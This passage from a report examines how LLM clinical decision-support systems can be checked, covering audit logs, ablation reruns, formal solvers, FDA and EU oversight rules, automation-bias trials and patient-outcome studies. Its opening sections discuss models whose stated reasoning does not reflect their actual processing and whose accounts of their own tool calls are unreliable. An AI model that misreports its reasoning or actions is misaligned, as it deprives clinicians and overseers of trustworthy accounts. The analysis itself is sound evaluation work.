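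Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically is also difficult. *SymDiag* (2026), which checks each step with formal logic, was the best of the methods compared on 240 general reasoning problems, but it scored only 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (October 2026) found no clinical study that compares a model's internal processing with its stated reasoning.

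*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation can explain a wrong output. The calf, the flight and the effusion could be exactly why the system recommended the injection, and the injection could still cause the woman to bleed.

### What an audit trace records

An audit trace is a stored log of what a system did. Lu and colleagues' agent, MedTRACE, logs its tool calls, the source of each piece of evidence, the verifier's decision about that evidence and each revision of the diagnosis. The program records the tool calls itself, so if the log contains a lookup of the woman's kidney result at 14:02, the lookup happened. The model's later account of its tool calls is much less reliable.

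The log doesn't prove that the result influenced the plan. The system could fetch a clearance of 22, store it with its source, and still propose the same drug at the same time as for any other patient. The log also doesn't prove that the system used all the important information. A missing lookup is a useful warning, but the bleed may have been in a note that the system did load, and the log would look the same whether or not the model used it. VerClin, by Fan and colleagues, can trace why a guideline matched, but a model still decides whether the guideline applies and writes the final answer.

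The quality of the log also depends on how strictly someone checks it. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) counts a cited value as verified if it is within 0.5 or 5% of the real value, whichever is larger. This tolerance may be reasonable for most of the measurements in that study, but for creatinine in mg/dL it would accept 1.2 for a patient whose result was 0.8.

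### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make the system write down its findings before it reaches a conclusion, so that a radiologist can correct them, as in the pipelines described earlier. Bhowal and Mahanta's results suggest that the answer will often follow the correction. But when models in the MedThinkVQA study wrote their own image findings before answering from them, accuracy fell for all four, by 7.0 to 9.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and by up to 12.5 for MedGemma-27B. Findings written by experts helped a great deal, but a hospital would have to pay an expert for each case. Whoever writes the findings, the list doesn't show how the system weighed them, and anything left off it goes unchecked.

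A tester can also rerun the case with one stream removed. If the plan stays the same without the radiograph, the radiograph probably wasn't decisive. Like an image-swap test, this measures the system's behavior without relying on its explanation. But a single rerun proves little, because GPT-5.2 changed 22.7% of its cancer plans even when nothing was removed. Running the full case and five reduced versions four times each takes 24 runs instead of one. Cost is already a constraint in research, where the diabetes study ran its removal tests on only a random sample of patients.

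Removing one stream also doesn't remove facts that appear in another. If the tester deletes the woman's symptoms, the radiology request still mentions her calf. And the system may behave differently without the stream. Bhowal and Mahanta found that both of their models relied more on text when the image was removed, so a rerun without the image doesn't show exactly how much the text counted when the image was there.

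A hospital could instead buy a second, independent system and act only when the two agree. If each is wrong in 20% of cases and the errors are independent, both are wrong in 4%. With the correlation of 0.391 from the panel of nine judges, both are wrong in about 10%, which would still be a useful improvement. In another 20% or so, one system would be right and the other wrong, and a clinician would have to work out which. Two systems that read the same outdated kidney result will probably recommend the same wrong dose, so using different inputs might reduce shared errors more than using a different company's model.

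The strictest remedy is to allow only conclusions that a program can derive. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system, VERDICT, that does this when deciding whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. An LLM translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into formal conditions. It marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision. If a condition is unresolved, the solver can assume a value that makes the patient eligible, and the program lists the assumption so that a doctor can reject it. It also calculates the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which the models in *Beyond Accuracy* usually failed to find.

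VERDICT was more accurate than the LLM-only systems and the other logic-based systems on 552 patient–trial pairs from one collection and 363 from another. The result on the 552 pairs is less certain because the reference answers came from a panel of five GPT-5 judges, whose opinions are far from independent because they are all the same model. A clinician checked only a sample of those answers. The 363 pairs had official labels.

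The decision always follows from the formal conditions, so a change in the critical condition always reverses it. This guarantee doesn't cover the translation into those conditions. If the LLM turns "no recent bleeding" into "no active bleeding", the solver will correctly derive the wrong decision, although a reader can at least find the faulty line. A larger limitation is that such a system can only answer questions that have formal rules. Trial criteria and enoxaparin dosing are written as rules, so a program could derive the dose of 70 mg once a day. But no comparable rule determines whether the woman's breathlessness comes from a clot or from her kidneys. That is the most important question, and someone else would have to answer it.

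### Doctors' judgement can't be fully verified either

Defenders of these systems can reply that nobody verifies a doctor's judgement in this way. A doctor who suspects an embolism may also have reached the diagnosis first and found the reasons afterwards. Doctors also disagree with each other. Jo and colleagues cite multicentre studies in which expert teams reviewing pancreatic cancers differed notably on whether a surgeon could remove the tumour and how to treat it.

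This is a good argument against demanding proof of every conclusion before anyone may use the system. If we applied that standard to medicine as a whole, hospitals would have to close. The argument would be stronger if someone had put doctors through the same tests. But Jo and colleagues didn't ask the tumour board to decide each case four times, and Afolabi and colleagues didn't give physicians the wrong hints, so we can't tell from these studies whether doctors produce more stable plans or more faithful explanations than the models do.

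There are still reasons to treat a doctor and a model differently. A doctor can go back to the patient, press on the calf and ask whether it hurt before the flight. Her mistakes mainly affect her own patients, and the colleague on the next shift will make somewhat different ones. A model repeats the same mistake in every similar patient at every hospital that uses it.

The objection also doesn't show that checking the parts is enough to check the conclusion. Colleagues don't accept a doctor's plan just because every sentence in the note is accurate. They ask what else could explain the breathlessness and whether there is any reason not to give heparin. Displaying "all statements verified" beside a system's plan makes it easier for the clinician to skip those questions, and in the woman's case the question about heparin would have brought up the bleed.

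## Can the clinician do the checking?

US law partly assumes that clinicians can check the software's recommendations. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software lets a professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January.

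### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as ECG leads.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
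4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the inputs. A potassium result in the record and a doctor's note that an ECG shows atrial fibrillation are both medical information. A program that calculates the potassium result from the laboratory instrument's raw signal is a device, and an ECG trace is a pattern.

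Failing one of the four criteria makes software a device, which the FDA can regulate, but doesn't make it illegal. If software meets all four, the agency doesn't review it as a device, so the clinician has to do some of the checking that a regulator would otherwise do. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. The guidance says developers may sometimes need usability tests, but it doesn't call for evidence that clinicians actually catch wrong recommendations.

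### The same software with and without the image

For systems that combine several types of data, the legal status can depend on whether the software analyzes an image or someone's description of it. One example of exempt software takes a patient's age, sex and radiology report, identifies low bone density and small fractures in the neck from the report, and lists options for follow-up. If it looked for the fractures on the scan itself, it would count as a device.

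The FDA gives several such pairs. Each program in the left column below gives a single recommendation, which normally fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against these programs. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, states which further criterion each altered version fails.

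| The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that… | It does if the software… | Further criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, other diseases, age, sex and preferences | also analyses PET scans | 1 |
| summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | also analyses the image | 1 |
| recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | also analyses spectroscopy data | 1 |
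| predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts them for the next 24 hours | 4 |
| chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |

In both versions of the treatment plan for cognitive impairment, a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan. A doctor can read the diagnosis and the list of other diseases, but checking the software's analysis of a PET scan requires training in reading PET scans.

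A vision-language model that takes the radiograph and the notes together would be a device. A pipeline that handles the image and the text in separate programs might be only partly a device, or not one at all. The FDA counts summary information from legally marketed image-detection software as medical information, and it accepts that one product can contain both device functions and exempt ones. A developer could presumably pair an authorised image program with an exempt LLM that reads the program's written findings. The LLM would then weigh those findings against all the other information. That step is the hardest to verify, and the FDA would not review it.

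### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The third criterion covers software that informs a professional's judgement, for example with a ranked list of options. Software that gives one specific output or directive does not meet it. The FDA makes an exception if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. In one example, a program that usually lists several possible diagnoses may give just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

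In practice, the software decides which alternatives are improbable. For the woman with the suspected embolism, a program that wrongly dismissed her kidneys and a torn muscle as explanations would present a single diagnosis, just as it would if it had dismissed them correctly. The clinician would then not see the other explanations in a case where reviewing them would have helped.

The agency doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. The exception for single recommendations excuses only a failure of the third criterion, so now that the limit falls under the fourth,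 a program that gives one urgent recommendation remains a regulated device.

The woman's system would almost certainly be a device even if it didn't analyse her radiograph. Two of the FDA's examples concern suspected stroke and use a radiologist's findings rather than the scan itself. One indicates whether to start a specific drug. The other also uses information recorded on admission, and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The FDA considers both to be devices, partly because the decisions are urgent. Yan and colleagues' stroke framework, which takes each case as text and chooses a treatment, looks very similar to these examples.

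The reason for this strictness is automation bias. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them. Giving the woman heparin before the scan because the plan recommends it could be an error of commission. Failing to ask about bleeding because no warning appeared would be an error of omission. The agency says that urgency makes the bias worse, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the agency cites only one source for this concern, from 2004. That source is an aerospace conference paper. The claim is plausible, but more recent studies of physicians suggest that people also over-rely on software when they aren't rushed.

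### What the software has to show the clinician

The FDA recommends that, to satisfy the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A guideline should come with its date or version. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

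One passing example is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's conditions for each option, and reports whether any expected input was missing. Another example suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent, but it fails because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it took from the record, how independent its test data were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

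An LLM can easily list variables as influential, but the guidance recommends no test of whether those variables actually influenced its output. Covington expects developers of complex or adaptive algorithms to keep struggling to balance transparency with usability.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a requirement for high-risk systems, and it doesn't exempt software just because a clinician can review it. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

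Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Manufacturers must therefore satisfy both the AI Act and the medical device rules. Industry associations lobbied for a single set of rules but didn't get it. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the European Commission limit duties under the Act where product law already provides equivalent protection.

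The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, as the law firm CMS confirms. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, they apply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

The overlap may shrink before then. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for medical devices that use AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members would lose business from fewer independent tests, but that doesn't make the warning wrong.

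### What happens when physicians get wrong advice

Both legal systems rely on people noticing when software is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether physicians do, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They then diagnosed six invented cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received error-free recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

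About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given flawed advice scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the group given error-free advice. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by roughly 24 percentage points. The course may have helped, but it didn't stop flawed advice from lowering scores.

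The trial was small. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, so some participants may have dropped out. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the gap between 73% and 85% combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice.

An older and larger experiment separates the two and also tests explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 US hospital clinicians for an online study of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians received each patient's history, test results and chest radiograph, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points, was:

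| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations were heat maps on the radiograph. The biased model's maps highlighted irrelevant features, so an attentive reader could in principle have used them to reject its advice. But the maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, and this difference could have been due to chance. Based on the figures without explanations, clinicians would break even if the model behaved like the biased one for about one patient in five (2.9 / 14.2), and would be better off without it if it did so more often.

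Written explanations might help clinicians catch errors more than heat maps do, since prose is easier to interpret, or they might help less, since a fluent paragraph can make a wrong diagnosis sound reasonable. In the Pakistani trial, the wrong advice was prose written by a language model, and the physicians often accepted it.

Experienced clinicians are better at catching a system's errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

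None of these experiments put clinicians under the pressure of a real emergency, so urgency can't be the only cause of automation bias. This weakens the assumption behind the fourth criterion, that a professional with enough time and training will rely on their own judgement. But the participants knew that no patient would suffer, so some may have been less careful than they would be at work.

The models in these studies are old, but this matters less than elsewhere in the field because the researchers controlled the errors. The error rate probably matters more than the models' age. In the Pakistani trial, half of the cases in the flawed group contained an error. A current system would be wrong less often, which is good for patients overall but gives clinicians less reason to watch for the remaining errors.

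### How long does checking take?

Suppose a clinician needs T minutes to work up a case alone and R minutes to check the system's output, and has to start again in a share p of cases because the output is wrong. The average time with the system is

R + p × T

so the system saves time only if R is less than (1 − p) × T. If a case takes ten minutes and the clinician rejects one output in five, the check has to take less than eight minutes.

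Measured case times suggest that clinicians would have little time to check a model's answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial from late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, and those with only the usual resources took 565, a difference that could have been due to chance. Their median diagnostic scores were also close, at 76% and 74%. Newer models would probably give better answers, but physicians would still need time to read them.

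Checking against a real record is slower. The clinicians who tested VeriFact needed nearly two and a half minutes per statement, or about three statements in eight minutes. At that rate, checking the six statements behind the woman's corrected plan would take about 15 minutes, not including time to weigh them or look for omissions. A doctor who already knew her would be faster, since the VeriFact reviewers were reading strangers' hospital notes.

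Doctors have little time for checking, even in routine care. *Physician Time Spent Using the Electronic Health Record During Outpatient Encounters* (Overhage and McCallister, 2020) reports that US physicians used the record for an average of just over 16 minutes per visit, and spent about a third of that time, roughly five minutes, reading the chart. At the VeriFact rate, that would be enough to check two statements.

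Even short drafts take time to check. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. Physicians who had the tool spent 21.8% more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were 17.9% longer. A treatment plan contains more to check than a message reply, so reviewing one carefully is unlikely to be quicker.

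Critics of these systems conclude that reviewing the advice properly removes the benefit, and that a quick review isn't a safeguard. This argument is strong if the purpose is to save time, but weaker if the purpose is to make fewer mistakes, because a hospital might reasonably pay for a second opinion that takes ten minutes and catches a missed embolism. But hospitals often buy software to save time, and a clinician who is expected to see more patients because of it will have less time to check its advice.

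### What the clinician knows that the system doesn't

Clinicians do catch errors. In the Pakistani trial, even the physicians given flawed advice earned most of the available points, partly because some didn't consult the model. The trial physicians had only a written case, whereas a doctor at the bedside can get information that isn't in any input stream. The woman's doctor can notice that she looks pale and ask whether her stools have been black. The doctor might also learn that she has stopped taking a drug still on her medication list.

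Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested the value of such information in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with radiologists. Access to the patient's clinical history improved the radiologists' readings of chest radiographs, but access to an AI system's predictions didn't reliably do so, even though the system was often more accurate than they were. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. They also made the double-counting mistake described earlier, treating the predictions and their own reading as independent although both came from the same film.

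So clinicians can distrust a system that is right and still follow one that is wrong. Telling them to be more skeptical would lead them to follow fewer wrong outputs but also to distrust more correct ones. They need a way to tell which outputs to doubt.

Clinicians are probably most useful for checking facts that require examining or asking the patient, such as whether the patient is bleeding, and for judging whether the plan suits that patient. They are a poor choice for checking 40 statements against a long record, because this is slow and software already does it about as well. Software can also check the dose against the label. If it does both reliably, clinicians can use their few minutes on the questions it can't answer.

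### Directing attention to the weakest link

An interface can help by showing the clinician where an error is most likely or would do most harm. Suppose a plan depends on twelve steps and the clinician has time to check two. If she picks them at random, those two will contain one-sixth of the errors on average. The interface could triple that share by directing her to two steps that account for half of the errors.

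One way to choose is by the system's own confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and six cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. According to Syfrah, a website that summarises trial registrations, one group first saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets. Each recommendation then came with a coloured confidence signal. Red meant low confidence, and green appeared only when an ensemble (a set of model answers) gave full confidence.

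This design is a fair test of whether physicians respond to such signals, but it can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the signals, because the same group received both. The accuracy figure is only an average, and a high one could make physicians less careful. The signals are more useful, but only if confidence is lower when the advice is wrong. Other models can probably detect errors that researchers insert more easily than errors the models share. In Lotfinia and colleagues' audit of radiograph readers, every system's mean confidence in its wrong answers was above 80%, so many of those answers might have received a green signal.

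Another approach makes people think before they accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this outside medicine, by having people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed many. They also liked these designs less, which is a practical problem because doctors already click through many alerts without reading them.

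Deciding first has another advantage in medicine. If the woman's doctor writes down "embolism or fluid from the kidneys" before seeing the system's answer, her opinion is at least independent of the system's, and she can look more closely wherever the two disagree. But she has to do the original work herself, so the system serves as a second opinion and saves little time.

Developers can also reserve interruptions for serious problems. In the tool that a trial in Kenya tested, only a red warning requires the clinician to stop and look. A similar rule for the woman's plan could leave the calf, the flight and the arithmetic of the dose on a second screen, and open with three items:

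- A stomach bleed four months ago is in the record, but the plan doesn't mention it.
- The guideline supports treatment before the scan only if her bleeding risk is low. Is it?
- Failing kidneys could also explain the effusion and the breathlessness.

A doctor could read this list in under a minute and would probably delay the injection. Software could find the first item by searching the record for facts that the embolism guideline mentions, and the second by comparing the guideline's conditions with the plan. The third is harder, because the program has to identify an alternative that the diagnosing model ruled out. If the same model writes the list, it may rule out the alternative again.

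A short list also makes the unlisted items look safe. If the program had missed the bleed, a clinician who relied on the list might be less likely to find it than one who read the notes without a list. Testers could measure this by leaving a serious error off the list in some cases and counting how often clinicians still find it. They should also record how long the review takes, because clinicians may not keep using an interface on a busy shift if it catches more errors by doubling the reading time.

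## Can results in patients stand in for checking the reasoning?

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody has fully explained how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. Plausible reasoning about mechanisms has also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. In 1989, a randomised trial showed that two of these drugs increased deaths.

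If results in patients were the standard, a hospital would need a trial in which patients did better with the decision-support system than without it. It wouldn't need to know how the system weighs a swollen calf against failing kidneys, whether its explanations are faithful, or whether it used the radiograph. The system's omissions would count against it whenever they harmed someone.

This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation before a system is used, but a weaker one against checking each output. Doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works, but they still measure its level in each patient's blood because slightly too much is poisonous. If a system prevents three deaths and causes one through a wrong dose, the results of a trial will rightly be in its favour, but a dose check might have prevented the death it caused.

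A lithium tablet will also be the same next year, whereas a developer may replace a language model within months. Since the system gives different advice to each patient, testing it is more like testing a doctor than a drug. The trial measures the average effect of one version on the patients enrolled at the participating clinics.

### What the Kenyan trial found

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. GPT-4o read the free text and structured fields the clinician entered in the patient's record and returned advice with a green, yellow or red signal. Its instructions were meant to keep the advice in line with Kenya's national guidelines. The inputs did not include images.

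The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without the tool. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later, and a panel of family physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis.

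Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) is also compatible with no effect. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while another had 90 with it and 585 without. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure matches the adjusted odds ratio, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

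The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the note, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to the same clinic network found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. If errors fell that much, the effect on patients was too small or too slow for the trial to detect.

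*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that researchers face a trade-off in any such trial. Deaths matter more than changes in the notes, but they have many other causes, so it is harder to attribute a change in deaths to the tool.

Fourteen days is also a short time to follow patients. Michigan Public describes a visit in which a yellow signal prompted a clinical officer to listen to a baby's heart. She heard a murmur, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. If she had missed it, the child might have come to harm only after follow-up in a trial like this one had ended.

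The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts helps explain the result. The physicians rated 91.8% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Since so few alerts were unsafe, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to follow good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Someone had to read the alerts to learn this, because the failure rates alone could not have shown whether the advice was bad or the clinicians weren't using it.

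### Why rare harms need much larger trials

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool "safe" in their abstract, but later explain, more accurately, that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. If a harm never occurs among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is about one in 1,600 for the 4,693 patients in the group with the tool. A fatal error that occurs once in 2,000 patients would have had a 10% chance of not occurring in that group. If it had occurred once or twice, the reviewers would still have had to recognise it among the trial's other deaths and hospital admissions.

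Comparing two groups takes even more patients. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common approximation is

patients per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than unrelated patients. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the total by 1.5.

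| Change to detect | Patients in both groups | With the allowance for shared clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 4,700 | 7,100 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 22,000 | 33,000 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions fall by a quarter, from 0.37% | 122,000 | 183,000 |
| A harm doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 480,000 | 720,000 |

The first row shows the effect that Agweyu and colleagues planned for. Their target of 9,000 patients included an allowance for losing some. Detecting a difference half as large requires more than four times as many patients. They mention simulations in which detecting modest changes in rare events, such as deaths, required more than 100,000 patients, and one of the researchers told Michigan Public that about 139,000 would be needed. They decided not to extend the trial.

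Even a trial of that size would provide little evidence about patients it hardly included. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were over 55, and the trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral. The 68-year-old woman with the suspected embolism would probably not have been eligible.

### Have systems that read both images and records been tested in patients?

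Few of these systems have results in patients. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 studies of prediction models that combine sources, such as a scan and clinical data. None tested its model on new patients as they came in, and only 12 tested what happens when a whole source is missing. Yet 84.0% of the older studies and an estimated 87.7% of the recent ones claimed that the model could be clinically useful or would improve care. The review included only studies that compared a combined model with a single-source one, so a trial of a language-model system could fall outside its scope.

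At least one trial has measured how such a system affects results in patients. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, describe OrthoPilot, which reads hospital records, radiographic images, laboratory results and vital signs, and retrieves guidelines. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they randomised 8,240 patients at a Shanghai hospital to usual care or to care in which doctors received OrthoPilot's advice before deciding. With OrthoPilot, patients had shorter stays, and the number treated per bed over the eight months rose from 11.90 to 13.06. Doctors reported less mental effort, and patients were more satisfied with the information they received.

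None of the four groups of outcomes covered complications, readmissions or how well patients could walk afterwards. A shorter stay could mean that patients recovered faster or that they went home too early. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established lasting benefit after discharge. The trial is good evidence that a hospital can run such a system at scale, but it can't replace checking whether the advice was right.

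In a separate study, 30 physicians worked through 1,870 complex cases with and without OrthoPilot, making three diagnoses and a surgical plan for each. The share of cases that met the study's standard for the whole sequence rose from 16.6% without OrthoPilot to 27.2% with it, a large improvement that still left nearly three-quarters of cases below the standard.

Two other prospective studies from 2026 came less close to testing whether patients benefit. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Microsoft Copilot the chest radiographs and clinical details of patients at a Turkish clinic. It measured how often the models agreed with lung specialists, not whether patients recovered. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, previously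 studied in simulated consultations, in a real primary care clinic. AMIE's plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, but it worked only by text chat and had no access to patient records.

### Ten models and the diagnoses of a South African hospital

Researchers can also use past cases to compare models' answers with doctors' decisions. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, did this at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. They gave the patients' notes, vital signs, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports to ten models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody used the models' advice to treat patients.

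*Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' diagnoses with those recorded on the ward. For 300 of the 539 cases, two specialists reviewed the case separately and then agreed on an answer, which was treated as the true diagnosis. Three of the ten models then scored the models' answers and the ward diagnoses against the specialists' answer. Every model did better than the ward in at least 62% of cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in about 79%. The version of the paper submitted to a journal in August gives a range of 60–80%.

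These percentages probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward doctors disagreed. Ward notes often lacked a list of alternative diagnoses, which counted for a fifth of the score. The models also received a complete file, including the results of tests that the ward doctors had to think to order. Still, the models' average lead was nearly as large in the other 139 cases, and all ten models scored higher than the ward doctors on the diagnosis itself.

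The specialists' answers may also be wrong. More senior specialists re-examined the 20 cases where the models and the first panel disagreed most, and nine of the ten models scored better against the new answers than the first panel did. The senior specialists had seen the diagnoses from both the models and the first panel, and 20 hand-picked cases can't show that models are better than specialists in general. But the re-examination does show that the study measures agreement with expert opinion, not results in patients.

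Depending on the model, 10% to 18% of outputs received a low safety score, meaning that major harm was likely if doctors acted on them, compared with about 22% of ward diagnoses. These rates depend heavily on the scoring. When the researchers adjusted the scores to match those of human panels, who were more lenient, and applied a stricter cut-off, the rates fell below 3% for both the models and the ward, with little difference between them. The Claude models gave no diagnosis in about 35% of cases, mostly because they accepted at most 100 images, and the averages don't penalize them for these missing diagnoses.

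### What monitoring after deployment can detect

Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because some side effects appear only after very many people have taken them. Hospitals can monitor decision support in the same way, and Bassett and colleagues recommend tracking how often a system gives unsafe advice. Some problems, such as missing answers, a sudden rise in red alerts, or clinicians overriding the advice more often, would show up in the logs within days.

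Other technical failures are less visible. Bassett and colleagues at first sent the models radiology reports at a resolution too low for anyone to read, and discovered this only when they analysed the 20 disputed cases. Making the reports readable raised the scores by only about 6% on average, so a hospital that monitored average performance could easily have missed the fault. A program that checked whether each report was legible would have caught it on the first day.

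Reviewing a sample of cases finds common errors but not rare ones. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an earlier version of AI Consult, reviewers examined 1,469 visits, or 1.9% of the clinics' consultations over three months. If a random sample of that size contains no case of a particular error, the error could still occur in up to one in 490 patients. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations during those months, so up to 75 patients could have been affected.

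Monitoring outcomes can be faster, at least when the outcomes are common. If treatment failure rose from 2% to 2.5%, a network would need results from about 6,600 patients to have an 80% chance of noticing. The Kenyan clinics saw that many patients in just over a week. But research assistants phoned every patient in the trial, which clinics don't normally do. Without the calls, a clinic may never learn that a patient got worse and went to another hospital.

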